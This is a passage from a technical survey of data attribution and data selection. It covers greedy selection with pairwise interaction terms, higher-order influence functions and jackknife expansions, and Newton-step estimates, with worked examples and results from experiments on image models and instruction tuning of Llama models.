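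The greedy rule never revises a choice, and Heo and colleagues have no guarantee of how close it comes to the best set. Konrad and Kuschnig show how this can go wrong in the related problem of finding the observations whose removal moves a regression estimate the most. They computed the best sets exactly and compared them with greedy ones. In a microcredit trial in Mongolia, the composition of the best set changed abruptly at one size. The greedy search could not drop its earlier picks, so at every larger size its sets moved the estimate less than the best sets did. In most of their other datasets, the greedy sets contained different observations from the best ones but had nearly the same effect, which is what matters for choosing training data.

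### When a high score does not mean redundancy

The greedy rule fails on the same example if the target is linear. If $f$ is minus the sum of the two parameters, the first-order scores are unchanged but every $\kappa$ is zero, so the greedy rule picks the duplicates, just as top-k does. The duplicates raise the sum of the parameters by 0.65, whereas $a$ and $c$ would have raised it by 0.72. The duplicates are still redundant, but the redundancy is entirely in the parameter response.

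An identity from Konrad and Kuschnig gives the size of what goes missing. In a regression with one parameter, let $W$ be the total pull ($x$ times the residual) of the examples already removed, and $G$ the curvature that remains. Removing one more example, with pull $w_i$ and curvature $c_i$, lowers the slope by a further

$$\frac{w_i\,G+c_i\,W}{G\,(G-c_i)} .$$

The $W$ term grows as more examples are removed. For the earlier cluster of sixteen copies against four opposing examples, the first removal lowers the parameter by 0.011. The last lowers it by 0.200, of which 0.150 comes from the $W$ term. When the target is the fitted parameter, the target-curvature score is zero for every pair at every step.

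The Hessian of $f$ breaks down into separate directions, each with its own curvature, and $\kappa_{ij}$ sums the agreement of the two shifts over these directions, weighted by curvature. If every curvature is positive, shifts that agree always count as redundant. But the held-out loss of a neural network need not be convex, so some curvatures can be negative, and agreement in those directions counts as complementary. If the first parameter in the regression example has a curvature of −1 in the target and its slope is unchanged, then after the choice of $a$ the duplicate $b$ scores −0.825, better than its first-order score. This score is correct, although the label "redundant" no longer fits its sign. With such a target, the duplicates beat $a$ and $c$ on retraining (0.861 against 0.749), because each step makes the next one more valuable.

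There is a subtler failure when the target is the loss on one test example. In logistic regression the target's Hessian is then $p_t(1-p_t)\,x_tx_t^\top$, with $t$ for the test example, and the pair score reduces to

$$\kappa_{ij}=\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{(p_t-y_t)^2}\;\phi_i\,\phi_j .$$

The interaction score from the curvature of the target depends only on the two examples' first-order scores, unless the target averages over held-out examples that depend on different directions in the parameters. Without such averaging, a pair of near-duplicates gets exactly the same score as a pair of unrelated examples with the same influence. Heo and colleagues average over many held-out examples in all their experiments.

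### How well it predicted retraining

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining on six pairs of dataset and model. They used logistic regression on MNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a small neural network on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and two regression datasets, Concrete and Parkinsons. For each pair, they used 50 groups of nearest neighbours by model output, with 400 members per group, or 100 for the small Concrete dataset. They removed each group, retrained from scratch and recorded the change in average held-out loss.

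First-order influence ranked the groups well in some settings, such as MNIST, but very poorly in the harder ones. Adding the target-curvature term gave the highest Spearman correlation in all six settings, improving it by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn, with their scores summed over the group, did about as well as first-order influence. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the result barely changed when the Hessian damping varied from 0.005 to 0.1.

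This is a stricter test of ranking than the 2019 experiments on logistic regression, where the largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest. Here all groups for a dataset have the same size, so an estimator can't score well just by predicting larger effects for larger groups. With only 50 groups, chance alone can move a correlation near zero by about 0.14, so small differences between methods mean little, but 0.67 is far outside that range. The neighbours may not be near-duplicates, because a confident classifier gives almost the same output for two sevens however differently they are written. Many of these groups probably contain examples of one class at a similar level of confidence.

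### The case against the older correction

Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues to the target-curvature term either barely changed the correlation or reduced it substantially. The correction was also unstable when added to first-order scores in the same test. Heo and colleagues attribute this instability to trained parameters that may not vary smoothly with the data weights.

One weakness of the argument is that the target-curvature term uses the combined shift $s_S$, which is the first derivative of the same path of trained parameters. If the path is too rough to have a useful second derivative, its first derivative may be unreliable too, and the quadratic term squares any error in it. The argument also can't apply to penalized logistic regression, where the path is smooth.

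A simpler explanation is the choice of target. Training and held-out data come from the same distribution, so parameters that minimise the training loss also nearly minimise the average held-out loss, and its slope $\nabla f$ is small. The first-order score and the parameter-response term are both products with $\nabla f$, so they shrink with it. The target-curvature term remains because it does not contain $\nabla f$.

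In the one-parameter example, suppose the training set has four examples with label 0 and two with label 1, and the test data has the same proportions. The fitted value of 1/3 also minimises the test loss, so the slope is zero. Removing both label-1 examples raises the test loss by 0.056. The first-order estimate and the parameter-response term are both 0, and the target-curvature term is 0.025, less than half of the actual increase.

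On this account, each method suits the target it was tested on. Basu and colleagues looked mainly at a single misclassified test example, where the slope is steep, and found gains from the parameter response in logistic regression. A target with a steep slope and no curvature in the model's outputs, such as the margin between two classes, would help distinguish the two explanations, but none of the six settings has such a target.

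The other complaint, that the older correction lacks a comparable pairwise structure, sits badly with its double sum over pairs, and Basu and colleagues themselves note that this part "has pairwise dependencies among samples". For logistic regression the entry for examples $i$ and $j$ even has a readable form:

$$p_i(1-p_i)\;\big(\nabla f^\top H^{-1}x_i\big)\;\big(x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j\big)\;(p_j-y_j).$$

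The third factor in the older term is the similarity of the two training inputs, so a pair with unrelated inputs scores zero even when the target is a single test example. In that respect, the older term detects duplicates better than the newer score. However, it is not symmetric in $i$ and $j$, and in a neural network it takes an extra Hessian-vector product for each candidate, which is a fair reason to prefer the newer score at scale. Once these products are computed, a greedy search could keep running sums for the older term too.

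### Redundancy in top-k selection

Top-k selection is suited to choosing a single example. When thousands are chosen, the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, and each is scored as if the others were absent. Heo and colleagues first measured the effect on small networks. They drew pools of 5,000 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, selected subsets of 500 or more images, and retrained on each subset alone. Top-k selection by first-order influence did worse than random choice. The correction from Basu and colleagues helped, but still did worse than random choice at most subset sizes. The greedy rule with the target-curvature term gave the lowest test loss.

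Class balance explains much of this. At small budgets, the subsets chosen by first-order scores contained images from only a few classes, and a network trained without any 4s can't recognise them. The greedy subsets were as evenly spread over the classes as random ones.

A class quota, a much cruder fix, might achieve part of the same gain. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, ran a similar experiment with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the training data, random selection reached 30.8% accuracy, influence functions 23.2% and TRAK 15.7%. Making each method take the same number of images from every class substantially improved all the attribution methods. So a good part of the harm came from class imbalance, which a quota fixes without any interaction term. But the greedy method that Tailor and colleagues propose reached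 35.3% without a quota, and still beat the attribution methods when they had one. Heo and colleagues did not include a class quota among their baselines, so it is unknown how much of their gain goes beyond class balance.

These experiments also differ from the setting the greedy score assumes. The score estimates the effect of adding examples to the data that produced the current model, but the experiments train a new model on the selected examples alone. At the start of that training, every direction in parameter space is unconstrained, so the old model's inverse Hessian no longer indicates how far a new example will move the parameters. The ranking is evidently still useful, but the scores do not predict the final loss.

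### Instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B

In the larger experiment, Heo and colleagues selected data for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. They first fine-tuned the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, computed all gradients at that checkpoint, and compressed them with a low-rank projection. For each of seven tasks, they used the likelihood of the correct answers on held-out examples as the target and selected 13,534 examples, again 5% of the pool. They then fine-tuned the original model on the selection.

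One baseline, the 2024 method LESS, ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of the target examples. Two other baselines, NV-Embed and RDS+, instead retrieve candidates whose text representations resemble the target's. The scores below are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Random | Additive influence | LESS | NV-Embed | With interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
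| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.8 | 19.4 | 41.8 | 58.0 | 52.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.7 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 8.4 | 30.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 56.5 | 48.7 | 62.1 | 53.9 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
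| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 61.17 | 61.82 | 66.85 |

Selection with the interaction term gave the best result on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all seven. The comparison with additive influence best isolates the effect of this term, because both methods use the same checkpoint and gradients and differ only in the term. The average gap between them is 9.5 points, but half of it comes from GSM8K, where additive selection fell to 19.4%.

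AQuA distorts the other averages. Its questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, but LESS and NV-Embed scored below 9%. Scores that far below chance suggest a systematic problem, such as a learned preference for the wrong answer format, more than weak algebra. Without AQuA, LESS and NV-Embed both average slightly higher than random selection (69.9 and 70.7 against 69.4), and the interaction term still leads with 72.8.

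On GSM8K the two retrieval methods scored highest, RDS+ with 58.4% and NV-Embed with 58.0%. Heo and colleagues suspect this is because the task is narrow. Its problems are short, use elementary arithmetic and end in a single whole number, so the best training examples may be those most similar to the test problems. A penalty on redundancy would then use part of the data budget for variety that the task doesn't need.

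The interaction term adds almost no compute. With or without it, the pipeline took about 31 GPU-hours, 9.2 for the initial fine-tuning and 22 for the pool's gradients. Selection took 0.07 GPU-hours per task, or about four minutes. The greedy loop accounts for roughly 50 seconds of that, even though it evaluates some 3.7 billion inner products. On the same pool, LESS took 315 GPU-hours and NV-Embed took 109. The loop is fast because compression lets it work with short projected gradients instead of all 8 billion parameters. Compression also introduces error, because the estimator inherits every flaw of the approximate inverse Hessian.

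### Penalties with a tuned weight

Other groups arrived at nearly the same formula in 2026 from a different starting point. They subtract a penalty for similarity between the chosen examples and tune its weight instead of deriving it from the target.

*Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) scores a set by its total gradient similarity to the target, minus a constant $\lambda$ times the summed similarity of all pairs within the set. This amounts to replacing both Hessians in $\kappa$ with the identity and scaling every gradient to unit length. The penalty therefore weights all gradient directions equally, so it lowers the score for a pair of examples even when their gradients are similar only in directions irrelevant to the target.

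The experiments on a pool of about 270,000 instructions show how the harm from redundancy depends on the budget. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Share of the pool | Random | LESS | With similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

The penalty adds only 0.9 points at 5%, where top-k selection by LESS is well above random, but 2.7 points at 0.5%, where LESS has lost nearly all of that advantage. The full method also adds up to ten synthetic examples. In a separate breakdown at 0.5%, the penalty alone raised accuracy from 45.9 to 47.4. So additive selection doesn't always fall below random, even at the budget where Heo and colleagues found that it did, and the outcome depends on the task and the model.

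Varying the weight $\lambda$ over a 50-fold range changed accuracy by only 1.1 points. The best results came at small values, where the penalty does little more than remove near-duplicates. This weakens the practical case for deriving the weight from the target's curvature, at least for this benchmark. Zhao and colleagues also add a constant to every similarity so that none is negative. This makes the objective submodular, meaning that each addition is worth less the more one has already chosen. Some randomized algorithms have guarantees for such objectives, but Zhao and colleagues use the plain greedy rule, which these guarantees don't cover. The constant doesn't change the greedy rule's choices because it shifts every candidate's score equally in each round.

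In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) apply a similar penalty to pretraining data and, unlike Zhao and colleagues, check it against retraining on subsets. They start from a bound on how much one step can improve the target loss. The bound contains the first-order term minus a multiple of $\|s_S\|^2$. This difference is the estimator from Heo and colleagues with the same curvature assumed in every direction. The right multiple can't be known in practice, so they fit the weights on separate development tasks. They build the shifts from short summaries of the model's last layer.

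Min and colleagues tested their method on a transformer with 50 million parameters. Across five benchmarks, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.086 for their additive score alone and 0.360 with the quadratic terms. Part of this increase comes from each example's squared length, which the quadratic terms include. These self terms helped consistently, but they are a sum over single examples rather than interactions, so a better additive score could capture their contribution.

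They also varied the share of the data that each subset kept, on a science benchmark.

| Share of data kept | Additive score | With quadratic terms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 95% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The advantage disappears when the subsets leave out only 1% of the data. This is expected because the second-order term shrinks with the square of the change, while the first-order term shrinks in proportion to it. Yet the second-order term mattered a great deal when Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar images, which were also under 1% of the data in most settings. Removing similar examples shifts the parameters in the same direction, so even a small group can produce a large combined shift, whereas the shifts from random omissions largely cancel.

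### Redundancy without a curved target

All three penalties apply to shifts that point in the same direction. Tailor and colleagues instead measure how uncertain a prediction remains, given the examples already chosen. They treat the trained network as a Gaussian process, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and at each step they pick the example that most reduces the uncertainty at the target. Once the set contains one copy of an example, the covariance between the predictions at a second copy and at the target is multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+k)$, where $k$ is the variance of the prediction at that example before any selection and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise variance in the labels. This factor comes from recomputing the fit, so it applies even when the target is a plain prediction, for which the target-curvature score is zero. The exact version of this greedy rule is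 guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in their measure of uncertainty.

However, the criterion ignores labels. Two similar inputs with opposite labels count as redundant, although they are complementary under $\kappa$. An example that pushes a prediction the wrong way also scores as highly as one that pushes it the right way.

Tailor and colleagues tested attribution methods on a planted backdoor, where the responsible training images are known. They stamped a small pattern on 50 images from each CIFAR-10 class and gave those images a wrong label, so that the trained network mislabelled any image carrying the pattern. For a stamped test image, the responsible images are the 50 training images with the same pattern. Influence functions placed only 6% of them in their top 50, and TRAK placed 1%. A removal-based version of the uncertainty criterion found all of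 them. Masking probably contributes to the failure of influence functions, because when any one of these images is removed, the network can still learn the pattern from the other 49. However, finding the group did not require an interaction model, since ranking the training images by how similar their internal features in the network were to those of the test image recovered 98.5% of it.

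## Third order and beyond

Pairwise corrections ignore interactions among three or more examples, which near-duplicates also have. In the one-parameter example, adding three label-1 copies to the four label-0 examples raises the parameter from 0 to 3/7, about 0.429. The three single effects sum to 0.600. Each of the three pairs has an interaction of −0.067, which lowers the total to 0.400. The missing 0.029 is the interaction of the triple. It is positive because the pairwise overlaps also overlap with each other, so subtracting all three removes too much.

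This problem grows quickly with the size of the group. Eight copies form 28 pairs. The copies' single effects sum to 1.600 and the pair interactions sum to −1.867, so a pairwise method that computed both exactly would predict a change of −0.267, while the actual change is +0.667.

The triple's interaction has the opposite sign on removal. Removing the three copies changes the parameter by −0.429, which is the sum of −0.286 from the single removals, −0.114 from the pairs and −0.029 from the triple. A term of order $k$ multiplies $k$ weight changes, so odd-order terms flip sign between addition and removal, while even-order terms don't. For copies, all orders therefore push the parameter in the same direction on removal but alternate in direction on addition.

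### The higher-order infinitesimal jackknife

The method that Giordano and colleagues used to differentiate the fitted parameters twice works for any number of derivatives. They call the result the higher-order infinitesimal jackknife. Change the group's weights gradually, from $w^0$ at $t=0$ to $w^0+\delta$ at $t=1$, and let $d_k$ be the $k$-th derivative of the fitted parameters in $t$, taken at $t=0$. The estimate of order $K$ is the Taylor series

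$$\hat\theta(w^0+\delta)\;\approx\;\hat\theta+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{d_k}{k!}.$$

The total loss has no slope at its minimum for any $t$, so every derivative of that condition is zero as well. Let $g_\delta=\sum_i\delta_i g_i$ and $H_\delta=\sum_i\delta_i H_i$ be the group's weighted gradient and Hessian. Differentiating once, twice and three times gives

$$\begin{aligned}
H d_1 &= -\,g_\delta,\\
H d_2 &= -\big(2H_\delta d_1 + T[d_1,d_1]\big),\\
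H d_3 &= -\big(3H_\delta d_2 + 3T_\delta[d_1,d_1] + 3T[d_1,d_2] + Q[d_1,d_1,d_1]\big).
\end{aligned}$$

$T$ and $Q$ hold the third and fourth derivatives of the total loss, and $T_\delta$ holds the third derivatives of the group's weighted loss. In each line the new unknown appears once, multiplied by $H$, and the terms on the right use only solutions already found at lower orders. Giordano and colleagues prove that this pattern continues at higher orders. Each order therefore requires solving a linear system in $H$, and one factorisation of $H$ is enough for all orders and groups.

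The right-hand side has one term at first order, two at second, four at third, seven at fourth and 71 at tenth. The coefficients are the same for every model, so software can compute them once in advance.

Storing $Q$ would take $p^4$ entries, or $10^{16}$ for a model with only 10,000 parameters, but as with $T$, the recursion needs only its products with particular vectors. Giordano and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $\exp(\theta^\top x)$. The $k$-th derivative of its gradient, applied to vectors $v_1,\dots,v_k$, is

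$$\sum_n \exp(\theta^\top x_n)\,(x_n^\top v_1)\cdots(x_n^\top v_k)\;x_n .$$

One can compute this in a single pass over the data while storing only a vector of length $p$. For other losses, forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the product directly by tracking how a small move in a chosen direction changes each intermediate result. Applying the procedure to its own output gives the next order.

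Higher orders take more computing time. Each further pass multiplies the time for evaluating the gradient by a constant. If that constant were 2, a tenth-order derivative would take about a thousand times as long as a gradient. As at second order, each new group also needs its own computation. For a large network one can't factorise $H$, so every order needs its own iterative solve.

### A geometric series for linear regression

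The third and higher derivatives of squared loss are zero, so only the first term on each right-hand side remains, and $d_k=-k\,H^{-1}H_\delta\,d_{k-1}$. The factor $k$ cancels against the factorial in the Taylor series, so each term is the previous one multiplied by $-H^{-1}H_\delta$, and the expansion is a matrix geometric series.

Hu and colleagues write this series in terms of leverages. Let $X_S$ stack the group's feature vectors as rows, and let $M=X_SH^{-1}X_S^\top$. The diagonal of $M$ contains the members' leverages and the other entries contain their cross-leverages. With $r_S$ for the members' residuals, the exact effect of removing the group on a prediction at $x_t$ is

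$$\Delta_f(S)=-\,x_t^\top H^{-1}X_S^\top\,(I-M)^{-1}\,r_S,\qquad (I-M)^{-1}=I+M+M^2+\cdots$$

They prove that the estimate of order $k$ is the series truncated after $M^{k-1}$, its $k$th term. First-order influence keeps only the identity matrix and so contains no leverages. When training points are added, the leading minus sign disappears and the inverse becomes $(I+M)^{-1}=I-M+M^2-\cdots$.

The powers of $M$ show how larger interactions arise. The entry of $M^2$ for examples $i$ and $k$ is $\sum_j h_{ij}h_{jk}$, a sum over chains from $i$ through $j$ to $k$. Two examples with no cross-leverage can therefore interact through a third that resembles both.

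A chain can also go to another example and back, which explains the complementary pair that the second-order formula missed. Example $b$ had no residual of its own, but the chain from $a$ to $b$ and back to $a$ contributes at third order. This contribution of +1 has the right sign but is fifteen times the actual interaction of +0.067. With a penalty of 10 instead of 1, which makes the change from the two examples smaller, the third-order estimate is 0.0010 and the actual interaction is 0.0006.

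### When more terms help

A matrix geometric series converges if the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is below 1. For removal, this eigenvalue is the largest share of the total curvature that the group supplies in any direction of parameter space. It can't exceed 1, because $H$ includes the group's own curvature. It equals 1 only if the remaining examples have no curvature in some direction, in which case they no longer determine a unique model. So for removal the series converges whenever the retrained model is unique.

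When a group is added, $H$ doesn't yet include it, so the eigenvalue has no upper limit. The series converges only if the new examples have less curvature than the existing data in every direction.

For $c$ exact copies, the eigenvalue is $u=cq$, with $q=x^\top H^{-1}x$ as before. The order-$k$ estimate is $1-u^k$ times the actual effect of removing the copies and $1-(-u)^k$ times the actual effect of adding them. The table applies these formulas to the running example, with removals given as the size of the fall.

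| Change | $u$ | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 10 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 2 of 2 copies | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Removing 16 of 16 copies | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.288 | 0.390 | 0.714 | 0.800 |
| Adding 2 copies to the four | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Adding 8 copies to the four | 2.00 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 6.0 | −682 | 0.667 |

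The estimates for both removals rise steadily towards the right answer, but much more slowly when there are more copies. Getting within 1% takes five orders for the two copies and 21 for the sixteen. With 76 copies against the same four examples it would take 90, so in this example heavy duplication requires slightly more than one order per copy.

Adding eight copies is harder to predict than removing sixteen because a power series converges to the same distance in both directions from its starting point. Starting from four examples, removing four units of weight reduces the curvature to zero and leaves the fitted parameter undefined. The series therefore also fails when more than four units are added, even though adding data causes no problem for the model itself.

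The error for near-duplicates falls between the errors for unrelated examples and exact copies. For the balanced pair with leverage 0.3 each, the relevant eigenvalue is the leverage plus the cross-leverage. After three orders, the estimate is 3% too small if the examples are unrelated, 9% if their cross-leverage is 0.15, and 22% if they are exact copies.

A negative cross-leverage speeds up convergence. The earlier cancellation example removed the two end points of a line, each with a leverage of 0.6 and a cross-leverage of −0.2. For the prediction in the middle, the relevant eigenvalue is only 0.4. The first-, second- and third-order estimates are −0.360, −0.504 and −0.562, and the actual change is −0.600. Even the second-order estimate is much more accurate here than the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects, which is −0.900.

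The speed of convergence also depends on the path along which the weights change. Basu and colleagues point out that their higher-order terms differ from those of Giordano and colleagues, partly because they hold the total weight of the data fixed. In the model with two separate parameters, removing the sixteen copies lowers the target by 0.800. The third-order estimate is 0.390 if the other weights stay unchanged and 0.712 if the total stays fixed, because each order then multiplies the remaining error by 0.48 instead of 0.80. Rescaling can also help with additions. In the one-parameter example, the fitted value is the share of examples with label 1, so a first-order expansion in that share gives the exact result for eight added copies. The estimate is exact only because every input has the same curvature.

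With other losses the series is no longer geometric, though it can behave similarly. Under logistic loss, the fitted parameter in the running example is $\ln(m/4)$, and removing a fraction $s$ of the copies changes it by $\ln(1-s)=-s-\tfrac{s^2}{2}-\tfrac{s^3}{3}-\cdots$. When 8 of 16 copies are removed, truncating the series at orders one through four gives −0.500, −0.625, −0.667 and −0.682, against an actual change of −0.693. When all 16 are removed, the series decreases without limit, which is correct because the log-odds fitted to the label-0 examples alone would go to minus infinity. When copies are added instead, the series diverges if more are added than were already present.

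### What the error bound requires

Giordano and colleagues bound the error without assuming a particular loss. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change that the reweighting makes to the average gradient, the average Hessian or any higher derivative used in the estimate. The error of the order-$k$ estimate then shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{k+1}$. Halving a small $\varepsilon$ cuts the bound by a factor of about 4 at first order and 16 at third order.

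The bound has several conditions:

- A solution exists for every weighting between the old one and the new one.
- The gradients are $k+1$ times continuously differentiable, and their average derivatives are bounded.
- The loss curves upwards, by at least some fixed amount in every direction, throughout a region that contains all these solutions.
- The change is small enough, relative to that curvature, for the Hessian to stay invertible along the whole path.

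In the one-parameter example with squared loss, the last condition reduces to $u<1$, so it holds for both removals in the table and fails for the addition of eight copies.

For leaving out one of $N$ examples, $\varepsilon$ is about $1/N$ if the derivatives are bounded, so the error falls as $1/N^{k+1}$. With only a finite-variance assumption, the rate is $1/N^{(k+1)/2}$. If the removed group is a fixed fraction of the data, such as a cluster that always makes up 10%, $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues note that these results guarantee a vanishing error for all groups only if the removed fraction goes to zero.

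The constants are also large. The bound on the $k$-th derivative typically grows as $p^{(k+1)/2}$, which is $10^9$ for $k=2$ and a million parameters. Giordano and colleagues acknowledge this poor dependence on dimension and suggest that models with more structure might allow better bounds. As it stands, the theorem gives no practical assurance for a large neural network, even one that meets its other conditions.

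They do identify one use, the bootstrap, for which first-order influence isn't enough even in theory. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by refitting the model on data resampled with replacement, so each resample drops some examples and duplicates others. If first-order estimates replace the refits, the spread of the results exactly equals the standard large-sample formula, so any improvement on that formula has to come from second order or above.

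### Tests on real models

Higher-order expansions are older than this general method, and most were used for cross-validation. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) used the link between influence functions and leave-one-out error to choose settings for kernel regression, which makes predictions from similarities between inputs. *Efficient Approximation of Cross-Validation for Kernel Methods using Bouligand Influence Function* (Liu, Jiang and Liao, 2014) replaced the ordinary derivative with one that also exists for some losses with kinks, such as those of support vector machines. Its approximation requires running the training algorithm only once. A later paper by Liu, Liao and colleagues, *Fast Cross-Validation for Kernel-Based Algorithms*, approximates cross-validation with a Taylor expansion that uses higher-order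 versions of the same derivative.

Giordano and colleagues left numerical experiments for later, and Basu and colleagues noted the lack of evidence from practical models. Two later studies provide some evidence, both using the method to put intervals around a neural network's predictions. Such intervals require $n$ models, each trained without a different one of the $n$ training examples.

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Discriminative Jackknife*, approximated these models with a recursion of the same kind. Like Basu and colleagues' formula, their second-order formula drops the third derivatives. They report that second-order terms were enough to estimate the retrained parameters accurately. In one test, a network with 100 hidden units learned a cubic curve from points that lay mostly near zero. Second-order estimates gave intervals that widened where data were scarce, whereas first-order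 estimates gave intervals of the same width everywhere. This is the improvement one would hope for, because isolated points have high leverage, which first-order influence ignores.

On four standard regression datasets, Alaa and van der Schaar's intervals contained between 93.8% and 99.8% of the outcomes, against a target of 90%. This is weaker evidence about the estimated parameters, since intervals that are too wide also exceed the target. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples, parameters and orders, which they say limits the method to fairly small networks.

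In *JAWS*, Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) directly implemented the recursion from Giordano and colleagues at orders one, two and three. They used a network with 25 hidden units and 200 training points, and drew the test data from a different distribution than the training data. The running times show how much computation each order requires.

| Dataset | Retraining | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
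|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 58 min 39 s | 1 s | 3 s | 11 s |
| Wine quality | 59 min 18 s | 2 s | 4 s | 12 s |
| Wave energy | 1 h 24 min 24 s | 4 s | 6 s | 16 s |
| Superconductors | 1 h 26 min 53 s | 7 s | 11 s | 21 s |
| Communities and crime | 1 h 25 min 42 s | 8 s | 14 s | 23 s |

Third-order estimates took between 3 and 11 times as long to compute as first-order ones but were still more than 200 times faster than retraining. On three of the five datasets, among methods that used the same approximate models, only the paper's intervals consistently reached or nearly reached 90% coverage. But this advantage came from reweighting the examples to match the test data and appeared at every order, so it is not evidence that third-order estimates are better than first-order ones.

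Prinster and colleagues also had to adjust the network for the approximation to work. They added a penalty on the parameters, using the smallest penalty for which first-order intervals covered at least 87.5% of outcomes in a tuning set. This probably left less for the higher orders to correct. They also damped the Hessian so that no eigenvalue was below 0.5.

Damping introduces an error that higher orders can't remove. In the running example, adding 1 to the Hessian lowers the first-order estimate for removing both copies from 0.222 to 0.190. As higher-order terms are added, the estimate converges to 0.267 instead of 0.333, because the terms sum to the solution of a damped problem. If damping was necessary to make $H$ invertible, a third-order estimate may closely approximate the damped solution but not the actual effect of removing the data.

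According to a theorem in the same paper, coverage becomes correct as the order $K$ goes to infinity with the amount of data $N$ held fixed. The proof lets $K$ grow in the rate $N^{-(K+1)/2}$, but that rate holds for a fixed $K$ as $N$ grows, and its constant can increase with $K$. A Taylor series can diverge even when each of its truncations has such a rate, so the conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption.

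Both studies left out one example at a time, which is the easiest case for a Taylor series. For one of the sixteen copies, with a leverage of 0.05, the third-order estimate is within about 0.01% of the true value. But even perfect leave-one-out estimates miss redundancy, so the expansion has to cover the whole group at once. There seem to be no published tests of third-order estimates on groups of near-duplicates. Attribution methods for groups, including Heo and colleagues' method, generally stop at second order.

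### A different method with the same name

In semiparametric statistics, "higher-order influence functions" are tools for correcting biased estimates of quantities that depend on unknown functions. One such quantity is the average effect of a treatment when patients' chances of receiving it vary with their characteristics. Statisticians first estimate the unknown functions, and errors in those estimates bias the final answer. *Higher order influence functions and minimax estimation of nonlinear functionals* (Robins, Li and colleagues, 2008) uses the higher orders to reduce that bias.

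Estimating the square of a mean shows the idea in a much simpler setting. Suppose the true mean is 3, so the answer is 9, but an initial estimate puts the mean at 2.8. Squaring this estimate gives 7.84. The first-order correction uses fresh data with average $\bar x$ and adds $2\times2.8\times(\bar x-2.8)$, which brings the estimate to 8.96 on average. The remaining bias of 0.04 is the square of the initial error. The second-order correction adds the average of $(x_i-2.8)(x_j-2.8)$ over all pairs of different observations, which supplies the missing 0.04 on average. Robins and colleagues show more generally that a correction of order $m$ leaves an estimation bias of order $m+1$ in the initial error.

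Both methods are based on the von Mises expansion, a Taylor expansion for quantities that depend on a whole distribution of data. Alaa and van der Schaar cite Robins and colleagues when they introduce it. In data attribution, the expansion starts from a model fitted to known data and predicts the fit to another known dataset, so one can check the prediction by retraining. In semiparametric statistics, it starts from an estimated distribution and approximates the quantity's value under the true distribution, which nobody can observe.

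The technical difficulties differ too. For a smooth loss with an invertible Hessian, the derivatives with respect to the data weights exist, and the difficulty is computing enough of them. In semiparametric models, as *Higher Order Tangent Spaces and Influence Functions* (2015) explains, higher-order influence functions typically don't exist, so statisticians use approximations that cover only some of the directions in which the distribution could vary. This adds a "representation bias", which they must balance against the estimate's variance.

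Both methods have terms for pairs of observations, but these terms measure redundancy only in attribution. The pair average in the example corrects a single number, and it would do so equally well if no two observations were similar.

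## Newton steps, rescaled scores and repeated refitting

A Taylor series converges slowly for a large cluster of copies because every term uses the original Hessian, which still includes the copies. A Newton step instead uses the Hessian of the changed dataset.

### The Newton step

Let $g_S$ and $H_S$ be the sums of the removed examples' gradients and Hessians at the original parameters. The slopes of the removed and remaining parts of the loss cancel there, so the loss on the remaining data has slope $-g_S$ and curvature $H-H_S$. A Newton step replaces this loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature, then moves to the quadratic's minimum:

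$$\hat\theta_{\text{Newton}}=\hat\theta+(H-H_S)^{-1}g_S .$$

When a group is added, the estimate is $\hat\theta-(H+H_S)^{-1}g_S$.

Squared loss is quadratic, so a Newton step gives the retrained parameters exactly. In the running example, the two label-1 copies have a total gradient of $-4/3$. Dividing this by 4, the curvature of the four remaining examples, gives a change of −0.333. First-order influence divides the same gradient by 6 instead of 4.

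For any loss, expanding the inverse of the new Hessian gives the same kind of geometric series as for linear regression. The series starts with first-order influence and the data-Hessian correction, and the higher-order terms continue that correction. A Newton step solves with the new Hessian directly, which sums all the terms and works even where the series diverges. With eight copies added to the four original examples, the tenth-order Taylor estimate was −682, but the Newton step gives the correct value of +0.667.

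Koh and colleagues evaluate the target function at the shifted parameters, so their Newton estimate also includes the target's curvature. If the target is the loss on a test example with label 1, the estimate for removing the two copies is 0.278, which is exact.

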